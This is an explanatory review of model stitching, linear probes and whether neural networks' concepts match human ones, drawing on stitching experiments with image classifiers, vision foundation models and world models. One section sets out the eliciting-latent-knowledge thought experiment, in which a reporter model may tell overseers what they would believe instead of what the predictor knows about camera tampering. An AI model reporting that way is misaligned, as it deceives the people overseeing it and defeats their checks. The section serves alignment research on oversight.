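# Model stitching and whether AI concepts translate into human concepts

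## What would it mean for an AI's concepts to translate into human ones?

Neural networks, the programs behind almost all current AI systems, learn from examples and form internal distinctions that no programmer wrote in. Some match distinctions that people draw, such as the one between cats and dogs, but others may have no name in any human language. A *concept* is a distinction that a person or a model uses to predict or decide, and an *ontology* is all the concepts that a person or a model uses to describe the world. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, don't yet know how far the ontologies of AI systems and people overlap.

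Part of the evidence comes from comparing networks with each other. In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained connection and check whether the hybrid still works. They often take a working hybrid as a sign that the two networks hold the same concepts, but the test doesn't show whether people hold those concepts too.

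### Layers, activations and maps between them

A network that tells photos of cats from photos of dogs takes a long list of pixel brightnesses as input. The first layer turns that list into a new list of numbers, the second turns that into another, and so on until the last layer produces a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The list of numbers that a layer computes for one photo is an *activation*. For a thousand photos, the activations of a layer with 500 units fill a table of a thousand rows and 500 columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's *representation* as this table. It records how the layer arranges the photos, including which ones lie close together.

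Suppose a layer has only two units. Its activations are (3, 1) for one cat photo and (1, 3) for one dog photo, and other photos of each animal give similar values. To detect cats, we can subtract the second number from the first and label every result above zero a cat. This rule is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum with a cut-off. An experimenter fits it on labelled photos and then tests it on new ones. The weights, here +1 and −1, define a direction in the space of activations. A direction or a single unit that responds to one recognisable kind of input is a *feature*.

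A second network trained on the same task might give (3, 2) for the same cat and (7, 0) for the same dog. One rule may convert every activation of the first network into the matching activation of the second: the new first number is twice the old second number plus 1, and the new second number is the old first number minus 1. This is an *affine map*, multiplication by a matrix plus a fixed shift, or h′ = Ah + b.

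Affine maps are simple to fit, but Klabunde and colleagues note that they preserve neither angles nor distances, so two photos that are close in one network need not be close in the other. They also report an objection to counting two representations as equivalent whenever an invertible linear map relates them. When a layer has more units than there are photos in the comparison, such a map will fit almost any pair of networks, whatever they have learned. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of similarity unless it also holds on photos that weren't used to fit the map.

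### Three meanings of "translate"

Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean different things by "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts these meanings by whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. The claim that a model's concept translates into a human one can be divided in much the same way.

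Saying that an AI's concept translates into a human one may mean only that the relevant information is present somewhere in the AI's activations. This is a very weak claim. The raw pixels of a photo carry the information that it shows a cat, and Baker and colleagues observe that, by this standard, a heart rate represents a person's excitement. Their classic example is the retina, whose output carries the identity of the object in view, although the brain has to process the signal a good deal further before a simple readout could find it.

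A stronger claim is that a simple map, usually a linear or affine one, recovers the concept. One reason for this restriction is that each unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, so a linear probe can read roughly what the rest of the network could. Another is that a complicated probe may compute the concept itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, cites the worry that such a probe infers features the network never uses.

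Keeping the probe linear reduces this risk but does not remove it. Baker and colleagues give the example of an image network trained only to name categories of object. A linear probe can read an object's pose from the network's middle layers, even though the network was not trained to report it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the general point that probing relies on activity that correlates with the state of the world, but does not show whether that activity affects later processing in the system.

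The strongest claim is that the recovered concept plays the same role for the AI as it does for humans. An experimenter can test part of this claim by intervening on the model. The philosopher Freiesleben (2023) says in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering it takes away the concept's role in the prediction. In the two-unit layer, the experimenter would move a cat photo's activation from (3, 1) towards (1, 3) and see whether the answer changes to "dog".

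Even a clean result would show only that the network uses the feature, which may differ from what a person means by the word. Freiesleben mentions networks that learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A probe for "wolf" could score well on such a network, and pushing the activation along the probe's direction could change the network's answer, even though the network was detecting snow. The test set would need photos with the usual backgrounds swapped to reveal the difference.

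A concept can translate in one of these senses but not another. It might play the same role in a model as in a person even though no linear probe can find it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, collects counterexamples to the hypothesis that models store concepts as straight directions, and treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. Probing is also limited because the experimenter must supply the label. A probe for "cat" can find a human concept in a model, but no collection of such probes can measure how much of what the model uses has no human label.

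### When a concept counts as human

Freiesleben defines a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, as people do with "metro". Which concepts count as human changes over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and hunters 100,000 years ago probably had concepts that nobody now understands. A person can also have a concept only partly, like a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones.

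Under this definition, a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can convey it. A distinction known only to a few chess grandmasters therefore counts, even if the person supervising a chess program has never heard of it. The definition excludes hunches that people act on but cannot explain.

Barez and colleagues define a machine concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) represent machine concepts and human concepts as two overlapping sets, M and H. Their candidate for a concept in M but not in H is the one behind move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and the program may have recognised a general pattern on the board that no person had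 thought of. A concept for which people have no word or ready equivalent is an *unfamiliar abstraction*.

Hewitt and colleagues also distrust the apparent overlap between human and machine concepts. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative in tone and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept its own label, as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from human "sentiment". However, they assume that human and machine concepts differ and do not try to measure the difference.

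### Identical predictions, different concepts

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave a well-known reason to doubt that checking whether a person and a model agree about enough cases can settle whether the model's concept translates into the person's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his argument in detail. A translator meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". Later the translator asks "gavagai?", and the speaker agrees when a rabbit is there and disagrees when it is an owl. "Rabbit" fits all this evidence, but so does "undetached rabbit part", because every rabbit has undetached parts. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, so the translator's problem is not just a lack of evidence.

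Linear probes have the same problem. A probe for "cat" and a probe for "undetached part of a cat" would train on the same labels for every photo, so they would end up with the same weights.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents* that two predictive models can assign the same probability to every possible observation, P(x | A) = P(x | B) for all x, and still explain those observations through entirely different hidden variables.

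*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that behave the same but differ internally. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel draws a single picture, which is its entire behaviour. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolution, and draws a skull. The researchers trained the other to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step to reduce its error. Each unit's response across all the pixels is also a picture, so they could compare the networks unit by unit. The evolved network came close to representing each regularity of the image once and separately from the others, while the trained network split the same regularities into redundant pieces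 and tangled them together.

These are toy networks, and nobody trains large models the way Picbreeder evolved its images. But they show that two networks can behave identically and still work differently inside.

Kumar and colleagues could tell their networks apart because they looked inside them, which Quine's translator could not do. Looking inside still leaves some ambiguity. A researcher who labels a unit a "borzoi detector" has chosen a level of description, and Barez and colleagues point out that several accounts can fit the same causal evidence.

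Some of this ambiguity is harmless in practice. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" always apply in the same places, so an overseer who confuses them will make no mistake about where the rabbits are. Confusing "wolf" with "snow" can cause harm, because the two concepts apply to the same test photos but to different cases later.

### Knowledge that overseers cannot observe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show why translation matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A learned predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions, people judge whether the forecast looks good, and the system carries out the sequences that look best. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one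 of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture in front of the camera. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must in some way have taken the tampering into account, but people looking at the forecast see only a safe diamond. Getting the predictor to report such facts is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*.

The obvious remedy is to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. The training cases are simple enough for people to know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and returns "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human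 simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and returns that belief. The two give the same answers on every training case, so the training data cannot favour the direct translator. They give different answers when tampering is too subtle for people to notice, and the reporter was meant for those cases.

A person can ask "Is the diamond in the vault?", but the predictor may have no variable for diamonds. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, identifies the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues imagine several kinds of mismatch. A model might describe the world in atoms where people speak of objects, or forecast society from high-level principles that never refer to any individual's beliefs or preferences. They worry most about a messy mismatch,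 in which a person would hardly recognise the model's internal workings as abstractions at all. They deliberately reason about the worst case, so any plausible scenario in which a method fails counts against it. Their argument therefore shows a way oversight could fail, but not how often real models would fail that way.

### From exchanged activations to readable models

Wentworth and Lorell infer that concepts converge to a large extent by default, because children learn new words from a handful of examples, neural networks contain much structure that people can interpret, and researchers have managed to graft parts of one network onto another. They use their mathematics of "natural latents" to look for conditions that would guarantee this convergence. But Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between AI and human concepts to widen again as systems surpass people, since people by definition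 don't yet know how to do what such systems can.

The hopeful view rests on a chain of three inferences. The first is that two models share concepts because they can exchange activations through a simple map. This inference fails if the map recovers information that the receiving network uses differently, or if the map itself has learned to do part of the task.

The next inference, that people share the concepts models share with each other, may not hold. Networks trained on similar data by similar methods could agree on distinctions that no person draws. Their agreement would then reflect their common training and be weak evidence about human thought.

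Finally, even if people share most of the models' concepts, overseers may not be able to read the ones that matter, since the concept behind a dangerous plan could be among the few that people don't share. And when the concept is as ordinary as a diamond in a vault, overseers still need some way to tell whether a reading reflects the model's state or only predicts what they themselves would believe.

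## How does model stitching work, and which models can be stitched?

To stitch two trained networks together, an experimenter freezes their weights and connects the early layers of one, the *sender*, to the late layers of the other, the *receiver*. A small new layer between them, the *stitching layer*, turns the sender's activations into input for the receiver. The experimenter trains only this layer, then runs the hybrid network on new test data and compares its errors with those of the intact receiver.

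### The stitching penalty

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, express this comparison as a single number. Let B₁ stand for the sender's early layers, A₁ and A₂ for the receiver's early and late layers, s for the stitching layer and L for the error on the test data. Then

stitching penalty = min over s of L(A₂ ∘ s ∘ B₁) − L(A₂ ∘ A₁)

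The sign ∘ means that the part on the right feeds its output into the part on the left. If the receiver alone misclassifies 6% of photos and the best hybrid misclassifies 8%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means that the sender's layers serve at least as well as the layers they replaced. (The paper's main text has "non-negative" at this point, which is a slip: by the formula a better sender gives a negative penalty, and the appendix uses the word that way.)

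The minimum is taken over all stitching layers of a permitted kind, so the result depends on what the experimenter permits. Without a stitching layer, even two networks that differ only in the order of their units would fail the test. Retraining all of the receiver's late layers allows too much flexibility, because Bansal and colleagues found that this could not distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one. They therefore use a stitching layer with little capacity. In a convolutional network, where each layer holds a grid of image positions with a list of numbers at each, the stitching layer applies the same affine map at every position and cannot move information between positions. In a transformer, it applies the same linear map to each image patch separately.

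In the earlier example of the cat and dog photos, the sender's activations are (3, 1) for the cat and (1, 3) for the dog. If the receiver's activations are the same points turned anticlockwise by 90 degrees and moved to twice their distance from the origin, a photo at (x, y) in the sender is at (−2y, 2x) in the receiver. This puts the cat at (−2, 6) and the dog at (−6, 2). The receiver's late layers add the two numbers and output "cat" if the sum is above zero. The sums are 4 for the cat and −4 for the dog, so the receiver classifies both photos correctly.

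If we feed the sender's activations directly into those late layers, both sums are 4 and the dog is misclassified as a cat. The stitching layer has to learn the matrix with rows (0, −2) and (2, 0), which applies the turn and the stretch. With that matrix, the hybrid's outputs match the receiver's exactly, and the penalty is zero.

### Early experiments on image classifiers

The method comes from Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, who called their stitched convolutional neural networks (CNNs) "Franken-CNNs". Their receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier that misclassified 43% of test photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Joining the networks without training a stitching layer raised the error above 99%. With a trained stitching layer, a sender trained on the same photographs added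 nothing to the error when the networks were joined after the first convolutional layer, 3 percentage points after the second, third or fourth, and 7 after the fifth. A sender trained to recognise places also added nothing after the first layer, but added 4, 7, 11 and 22 points after the second, third, fourth and fifth. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers compute general-purpose descriptions of an image, while later ones specialise in the task.

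Seven years later, two groups independently returned to the idea. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) used a single affine layer to join pairs of networks that had the same architecture but had started training from different random weights. The stitched networks often lost almost no accuracy. In the worst case, a cut after the first convolutional layer of one architecture, the stitched network kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Wider networks stitched better than narrow ones.

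They also examined the stitching matrices. If each unit in one network had a counterpart in the other, a matrix made almost entirely of zeros would be enough to stitch them together. They could set many entries to zero, but accuracy fell as the matrix became sparser. The networks' similarity was therefore spread over combinations of units, so comparing them one unit at a time would have missed some of it.

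Bansal and colleagues contrasted two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" picture, every training run produces a network with its own internal representations, incompatible with those of all other networks. In the "Anna Karenina" picture, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and stitched them at every layer. Stitching added at most about 3% error. When the sender had learned from images without labels (*self-supervised* training) and the receiver had been trained with labels, stitching added at most about 5%.

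These results fit the Anna Karenina scenario much better than the snowflakes scenario. So does an experiment with less detailed labels, in which the sender had learned only to tell animals from objects. The first half of its layers still worked about as well in a ten-class receiver as the receiver's own. Layers from better networks also worked in worse ones. Layers trained on 25,000 photos improved a receiver trained on 10,000, so the penalty was negative.

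Bansal and colleagues tested whether the stitching layer alone could explain a successful stitch by using an untrained sender with random weights. At late cuts the penalty was high, so the stitching layer could not make up for a sender that had learned nothing. At early cuts the penalty was low. A successful stitch in the first few layers is therefore poor evidence that two networks have learned the same thing, while one in late layers is stronger evidence. This weakens the finding that early layers are interchangeable across tasks.

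### Stitching in both directions

A wide network's layers improved a narrower receiver in these experiments, but the narrow network's layers did not work as well in the wide one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) explains why to expect this asymmetry. It proves that the stitching penalty, when measured with the usual training loss and counted as zero if negative, equals the usable information about the task that the receiver's activations contain and the sender's lack. "Usable" here means usable by the receiver's late layers after a permitted stitching layer. The penalty does not measure any extra information in the sender's activations.

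Within one network, a layer's activations can always be turned into the next layer's, because the network itself does this. The reverse may be impossible if the next layer discards information. Two representations can therefore differ greatly even when the penalty in one direction is low, so Almudévar and Ortega recommend training a stitching layer in each direction and keeping the worse score. They did this for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. Many pairs scored about the same both ways, but a substantial number scored better in one direction than the other.

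The score also depends on how demanding the task is. When 20 broad categories replaced 100 fine ones and the networks stayed the same, the pairs almost always looked at least as similar as before. Two networks might be interchangeable for telling fish from flowers but not for telling one kind of fish from another.

### Three ways to train the stitching layer

The formula depends on the best stitching layer but does not specify how to find it. Researchers have used three training targets, which can give very different results for the same pair of networks.

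*Matching activations at the cut* trains the stitching layer s to make s(B₁(x)) as close as possible to A₁(x), the activation that the receiver's own early layers produce for the same input x. For an affine layer, this is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. *Matching final activations* trains s to make A₂(s(B₁(x))) close to A₂(A₁(x)), so that the hybrid's last layer agrees with the receiver's. Neither method needs labels. *Minimising the task loss* does not use the receiver's normal activations, and trains s only to make the hybrid's answers correct or, in a variant, to make them match the receiver's answers.

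Csiszárik and colleagues compared training the stitching layer on the task loss with using least squares to match the receiver's activations at the cut. Training on the task loss gave nearly perfect accuracy on one architecture, while matching did well at some layers and very poorly at others. Least squares gives deviations in every direction equal weight, but a large deviation in one direction may leave the receiver's answer unchanged while a small one in another changes it. They got the most reliable results by starting from the least-squares solution and then training on the task loss, since training from random weights sometimes got stuck.

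However, high accuracy under the task loss can be misleading. In the cat and dog example, the stitching layer could output (x − y, x − y) instead of the rotated and stretched point. This would put the cat at (2, 2) and the dog at (−2, −2). The sums would still be 4 and −4, so the hybrid would make no mistakes, even though the receiver's own early layers never put a photo near those points.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue that this happens in real networks. They stitched layers of a network to other layers of the same network to find which one fitted each receiving layer best. The right answer is the layer itself. Matching at the cut identified it every time, but the task loss did so for only 64% of layers in a convolutional network and 24% in a small vision transformer. Under the task loss, some layers came out as more similar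 to a distant layer than to themselves. They attribute these errors to the task loss pushing the stitching layer towards activations that are outside the receiver's normal range but happen to produce correct answers.

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) accept both complaints and say that the task loss can be too "forgiving" and matching at the cut too "penalizing". They propose a compromise that compares the hybrid with the receiver at every layer from the cut to the second-to-last. The choice matters when a stitch is used as evidence about concepts, because reproducing the receiver's activations at all those layers is a harder test than only getting the labels right.

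### Large vision models

The early experiments used small networks, and most pairs had been trained on the same photos. Modern vision models differ far more in their training data and methods. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied several of them, chiefly DINOv2 and SigLIP2, in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*. DINOv2 was trained on about 142 million images, without labels or text, to give consistent outputs for different crops of the same image. SigLIP2 learned largely by matching web images to their captions. Both are transformers with 24 layers, and at the image sizes used in the study, both divide a photo into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, which makes them easier to join.

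Mai and colleagues trained on 14,260 satellite photos and tested on 1,612, sorting them into 62 kinds of land use, such as ports and hospitals. A linear probe on the intact DINOv2 got 46.7% right, and one on SigLIP2 got 53.5%. The stitching layer was a small two-layer network with a nonlinear step in the middle, rather than an affine layer, so it could do somewhat more than translate.

Task-loss training failed badly at early cuts. With DINOv2 as sender and a cut after layer 2, the hybrid reached only 25.1%. Mai and colleagues suspected that the training was at fault, because the error signal has to travel back from a single output through 22 frozen layers before it can adjust the stitching layer, which starts from random weights. By the standards of the earlier work, the low score would instead suggest that the two models process images in incompatible ways.

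Matching activations at the cut left only a tiny mismatch there, but the frozen layers amplified it, and the final activations ended up far from the receiver's. Training the stitching layer to match the final activations first, and only then on the task loss, raised accuracy at layer 2 from 25.1% to 51.7% with the same two models, cut and kind of stitching layer. Matching activations at the cut before training on the task loss raised it only to 33.1%.

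The table gives the accuracy in per cent for each cut. The last two rows are controls, explained below. A dash means the study's tables list no value.

| Sender → receiver, training | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, task loss only | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, final activations, then task loss | 51.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
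| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, task loss only | 38.7 | 50.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, final activations, then task loss | 53.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 (control) | – | 41.5 | – | 59.7 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP2 → SigLIP2 (control) | – | 50.5 | – | 62.0 | 69.4 | 68.9 |

(For DINOv2 → SigLIP2 at layer 6 the paper also gives 55.8, which is still above both controls.)

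At late cuts, the hybrids beat the linear probes on either model by almost 20 points. Most of this gain came from the extra training the stitching layer received, not from combining two models. Neither model had been trained for this satellite task, but the stitching layer learns from thousands of labelled satellite photos. Mai and colleagues therefore built a *self-stitch* control by inserting the same stitching layer into a single model, at the same cut, and training it in the same way. DINOv2 stitched to itself at layer 22 scored 69.9%, against 46.7% for the probe alone.

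The hybrids still compare favourably with the controls. At layer 22, SigLIP2 → DINOv2 scored 2.3 points above the better control, which means it got 37 more of the 1,612 photos right. On two other tests, one on butterfly and moth species and one on aircraft models, the better of the two stitching directions beat both controls at every cut in the tables. So the receiver's late layers worked at least as well with the other model's activations as with their own.

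Mai and colleagues go further and say that stitching fuses the complementary strengths of the two models. Their breakdown of individual photos gives this only modest support. The SigLIP2 → DINOv2 hybrid got 47 photos right that both controls got wrong, but got 40 wrong that both controls got right. Its advantage came mainly from photos that only one control got right, most of which the hybrid also got right.

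The control that stitched DINOv2 to itself at layer 6 scored 41.5%, worse than a probe on the intact model, even though nothing needed translating. Some of the loss at early layers must therefore come from inserting and training a new layer, so a failed stitch, like a failed probe, is weak evidence that two models differ.

A purely linear stitching layer connects DINOv2 and SigLIP2 well near the output, but less reliably near the input. For DINOv2 → SigLIP2, it reached only 26.1% at layer 2, about half of what the nonlinear layer achieved, but 69.6% at layer 22. In the opposite direction, it was within 4 points of the nonlinear layer at both depths.

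In another experiment, Mai and colleagues trained the stitching layer on about 1.1 million unlabeled general images instead of satellite photos. They trained it to match final activations, then fitted a linear probe to the hybrid. With a cut at layer 22, DINOv2 → SigLIP2 scored 53.8%, just above SigLIP2 alone and nearly the same as the 54.7% from a stitching layer trained on satellite photos. This is better evidence of a shared representation than the higher scores in the table, because the stitching layer had no chance to learn the task. But a cut at layer 22 uses only two of the receiver's layers, so the test provides little evidence about the rest of the network.

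Not every pair worked. CLIP, an older model trained on images and captions, did poorly as a sender. CLIP → DINOv2 scored 64.0% at layer 22, almost 6 points below DINOv2's control, while DINOv2 → CLIP scored 71.9%, about 11 points above CLIP's control. Almudévar and Ortega's analysis would predict this if CLIP's early layers discard details that the satellite task needs. A receiver cannot recover those details, but even a weak one can use them if the sender preserves them.

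Mai and colleagues also applied stitching to systems that combine a language model with two vision models, which normally run both vision models in full. When the two vision models shared their first 14 layers through stitching, the system kept 84% of the benefit of adding the second model while using 39% of the extra computing resources.

### World models used for planning

Classifying a photo takes one pass through a network, so small errors in the activations may not matter. They matter more in planning, where a planner uses a *world model* to try out sequences of actions before choosing one. The world model predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors build up.

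Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, stitched world models in two simulated navigation tasks, PointMaze and Wall. Each model used a different frozen vision network, whose output fed a six-layer predictor trained on the task environment. The vision networks were DINOv2, SigLIP (a predecessor of SigLIP2) and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The researchers joined the early layers of one predictor to the late layers of another and trained two small nonlinear networks, one at the join and one at the output.

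In PointMaze, the intact models reached the goal in 88% to 100% of trials and the hybrids in 72% to 90%. Wall was harder. DINOv2 → SigLIP succeeded there in 30% of trials when cut after the first layer, 38% after the second and 62% after the third, compared with 86% for the intact SigLIP model. SigLIP → DINOv2, cut after the third layer, succeeded in 64%.

Results with MAE depended heavily on the direction of stitching. In Wall, MAE as receiver succeeded in 42% of trials with DINOv2 as sender and 50% with SigLIP. With MAE as sender, success fell to 2% with DINOv2 as receiver and zero with SigLIP. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to MAE being a weaker planner, whose early layers lack information that the receiver needs. That can only partly explain the result, because the intact MAE model succeeds in 56% of Wall trials (66% by another figure in the paper), so its early layers contain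 enough information for its own late layers to plan with. Either the other models' late layers needed that information in a form the small networks could not supply, or, as Li and colleagues also suggest, slight mismatches grew over repeated predictions.

Their summary score somewhat overstates the hybrids' performance. It divides a hybrid's success rate by the product of the two intact models' rates, so if each model succeeds half the time, a hybrid that succeeds a quarter of the time scores 100%. SigLIP → MAE in Wall scores slightly more than 100%, although its 50% success rate is below the intact receiver's 56%.

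Li and colleagues left out a convolutional vision network because its activations did not fit the predictor's patch-based input. Stitching across architectures is generally harder, and *NinaXander* (2026), which joins recurrent and transformer language models, describes it as a problem that the early work left open. The world-model study also reports no self-stitch control, which would cut a predictor in half and rejoin the halves through a small trained network. Without that control, readers can't tell how much of the drop from 86% to 62% in Wall comes from differences between DINOv2's and SigLIP's predictors and how much comes from the stitching itself.

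## Does a successful stitch show that two models hold the same concepts?

A self-stitch control measures how much the extra layer lowers or raises performance, but it does not show whether a hybrid works because both networks respond to the same things in a photo. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this by training networks to rely on different information and then stitching them together. By their standard, two bird classifiers differ if one uses shape and the other uses plumage, even when their answers agree.

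### Colour stitched into shape

Smith and colleagues worked mostly with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and made coloured versions of it. In one version, each digit has its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1, so either colour or shape is enough to identify the digit. They used other versions to train networks that relied on known features. The *digit network* learned from images with random background colours, so it could identify digits only by shape. The *colour network* learned to name the background colour behind random digits. The *colour-only network* learned from plain patches of colour without digits.

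They joined each of these as sender to the digit network, then trained and tested the stitching layer on images where colour and digit agree. The digit network alone classified 97.8% of these images correctly. With a cut near the input, accuracy rose to 99.9% with either the colour sender or the colour-only sender. By the usual reading of the stitching penalty, layers that had learned only about colour worked better with a shape-based receiver than its own layers did.

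The outline of the digit might still pass through the colour network's layers, even though that network never used it, and the hybrid might then be working from shape. Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits. They joined the colour-only sender to a receiver trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST, and trained and tested the stitching layer on plain colour patches, which contain no shapes. The receiver scores 99.0% on digits, and the hybrid scored 100% on the patches at every cut.

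The 100% figure shows that layers trained on handwriting can sort colours once a stitching layer has assigned each colour to a digit. The 99.0% figure comes from a different test, so the gap between them does not mean that colour helped the network recognise digits.

In the next experiment, Smith and colleagues replaced the sender with randomly generated clusters. They picked ten random points in the activation space, one for each class, and generated 6,000 training examples around each by adding random noise. The digit network sorted these clusters at least as well as it sorts digits. They repeated this with a larger network, which was trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet and gets 76.1% of photos right. It sorted fewer than 5% of the noise examples correctly at the first two cuts, but 96.6% at the third and 100% at the last three.

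### Why one matrix is enough

Smith and colleagues think the stitches succeeded largely because the activations were well clustered, regardless of what the clusters represented. Linear algebra shows that a stitching layer needs little more than well-clustered activations to succeed.

Suppose a sender has two units, with activations near (2, 1) for red patches and near (1, 1) for green ones. The receiver outputs "0" for activations near (5, 0) and "1" for activations near (0, 5). The matrix with rows (5, −5) and (−5, 10) maps (2, 1) to (5, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 5), so the hybrid labels red patches "0" and green ones "1". A slightly off-centre red patch, at (2.1, 0.9), maps to (6, −1.5), which is still much closer to (5, 0) than to (0, 5). Swapping the matrix's two rows makes red "1" and green "0", and works just as well.

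The same holds for ten classes. Write the sender's ten class centres as the columns of a matrix C, and the ten places where the receiver needs them as the columns of T. If the centres are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then the matrix

M = T(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

satisfies MC = T, so it sends every centre exactly to its target. The columns of T can be any ten points in any order, and the classes can mean anything. In a layer with hundreds of units, ten random points are almost certain to be independent, which is why noise works as a sender. If the stitching layer also has a shift, as an affine map does, it is enough for the nine differences between one centre and the others to be independent.

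Training pushes classifiers towards this situation. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that, late in training, activations of the same class cluster more and more tightly around their centre. The class centres also approach equal distances from their common average, with equal angles between them. If two ten-class networks both reach this state, their centres form the same shape, and a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and a change of scale can map one set onto the other, whichever classes are paired. At the last layers, then, a colour network could still fit a digit network even if the stitch were limited to these operations.

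Smith and colleagues also took a network trained on greyscale digits, cut it in two, and rejoined the halves with a stitching layer. They trained this layer to make the network label each 0 as "1", each 1 as "2" and so on. When the cut was at a later layer, the stitched network gave these wrong labels about as reliably as the intact network gives the right ones. The intact network distinguishes 0 from 1, so a stitch that maps 0 to 1 cannot be matching concepts.

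The tightness of the clusters matters too. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise more widely around each centre, accuracy at one cut in an MNIST receiver fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The matrix argument is also exact only where each input has a single list of numbers, as it does just before the final classification layer. At earlier cuts in a convolutional network, the stitching layer has to apply the same small map at every position, so it can't map whole grids of activations to arbitrary targets. This may be why noise failed at the first two cuts of the ImageNet network, although Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training would have helped.

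High accuracy can hide differences in a hybrid's activations. Smith and colleagues estimated the *rank* of the activations in the first receiver layer after the stitch, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. At two of the five cuts, a sender trained on digits with random background colours gave a clearly different rank from one trained on images where colour and digit agree, although both hybrids were more accurate than the receiver itself. The receiver's activations at those cuts therefore differed between the two hybrids. Equal ranks would have been much weaker evidence that the activations were alike, since very different activations can have the same rank.

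### Birdsong and photographs

In a harder case, Smith and colleagues stitched a sender trained on ImageNet to a receiver that recognises ten kinds of bird from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. The hybrid had to sort photos from ten ImageNet categories. With the cut just before the final layer, it got 88.4% right, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on its own recordings.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because at that cut the birdsong network contributes only its last layer, which computes one weighted sum per class. The hybrid is therefore little more than a linear probe on the ImageNet network. Accuracy was 75.6% one cut earlier, just under the baseline, and 15.4% at the first cut. Smith and colleagues base their claims on the MNIST experiments and offer the larger ones only as support.

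Another of their large pairs, closer to ordinary practice, combines a network trained on ImageNet with one trained on a "stylized" version, in which local texture no longer predicts the category. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture, while those trained on the stylized version have to rely more on shape. The network trained on stylized images classified 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly by itself. With that network as receiver and the ImageNet network as sender, the hybrid was more accurate than the receiver alone from the third cut onwards, and reached 74.3% at the last cut.

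### Late layers in early positions

Bansal and colleagues joined only layers at matching depths. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined every block of layers to every other, across all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small image classifiers. A sender layer fitted almost every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, although they had expected it to fit only one or two at a similar depth. A block near the end of one network could feed a block near the start of another, and the hybrid still classified close to 90% of photos correctly. Stitching early layers into late ones generally failed.

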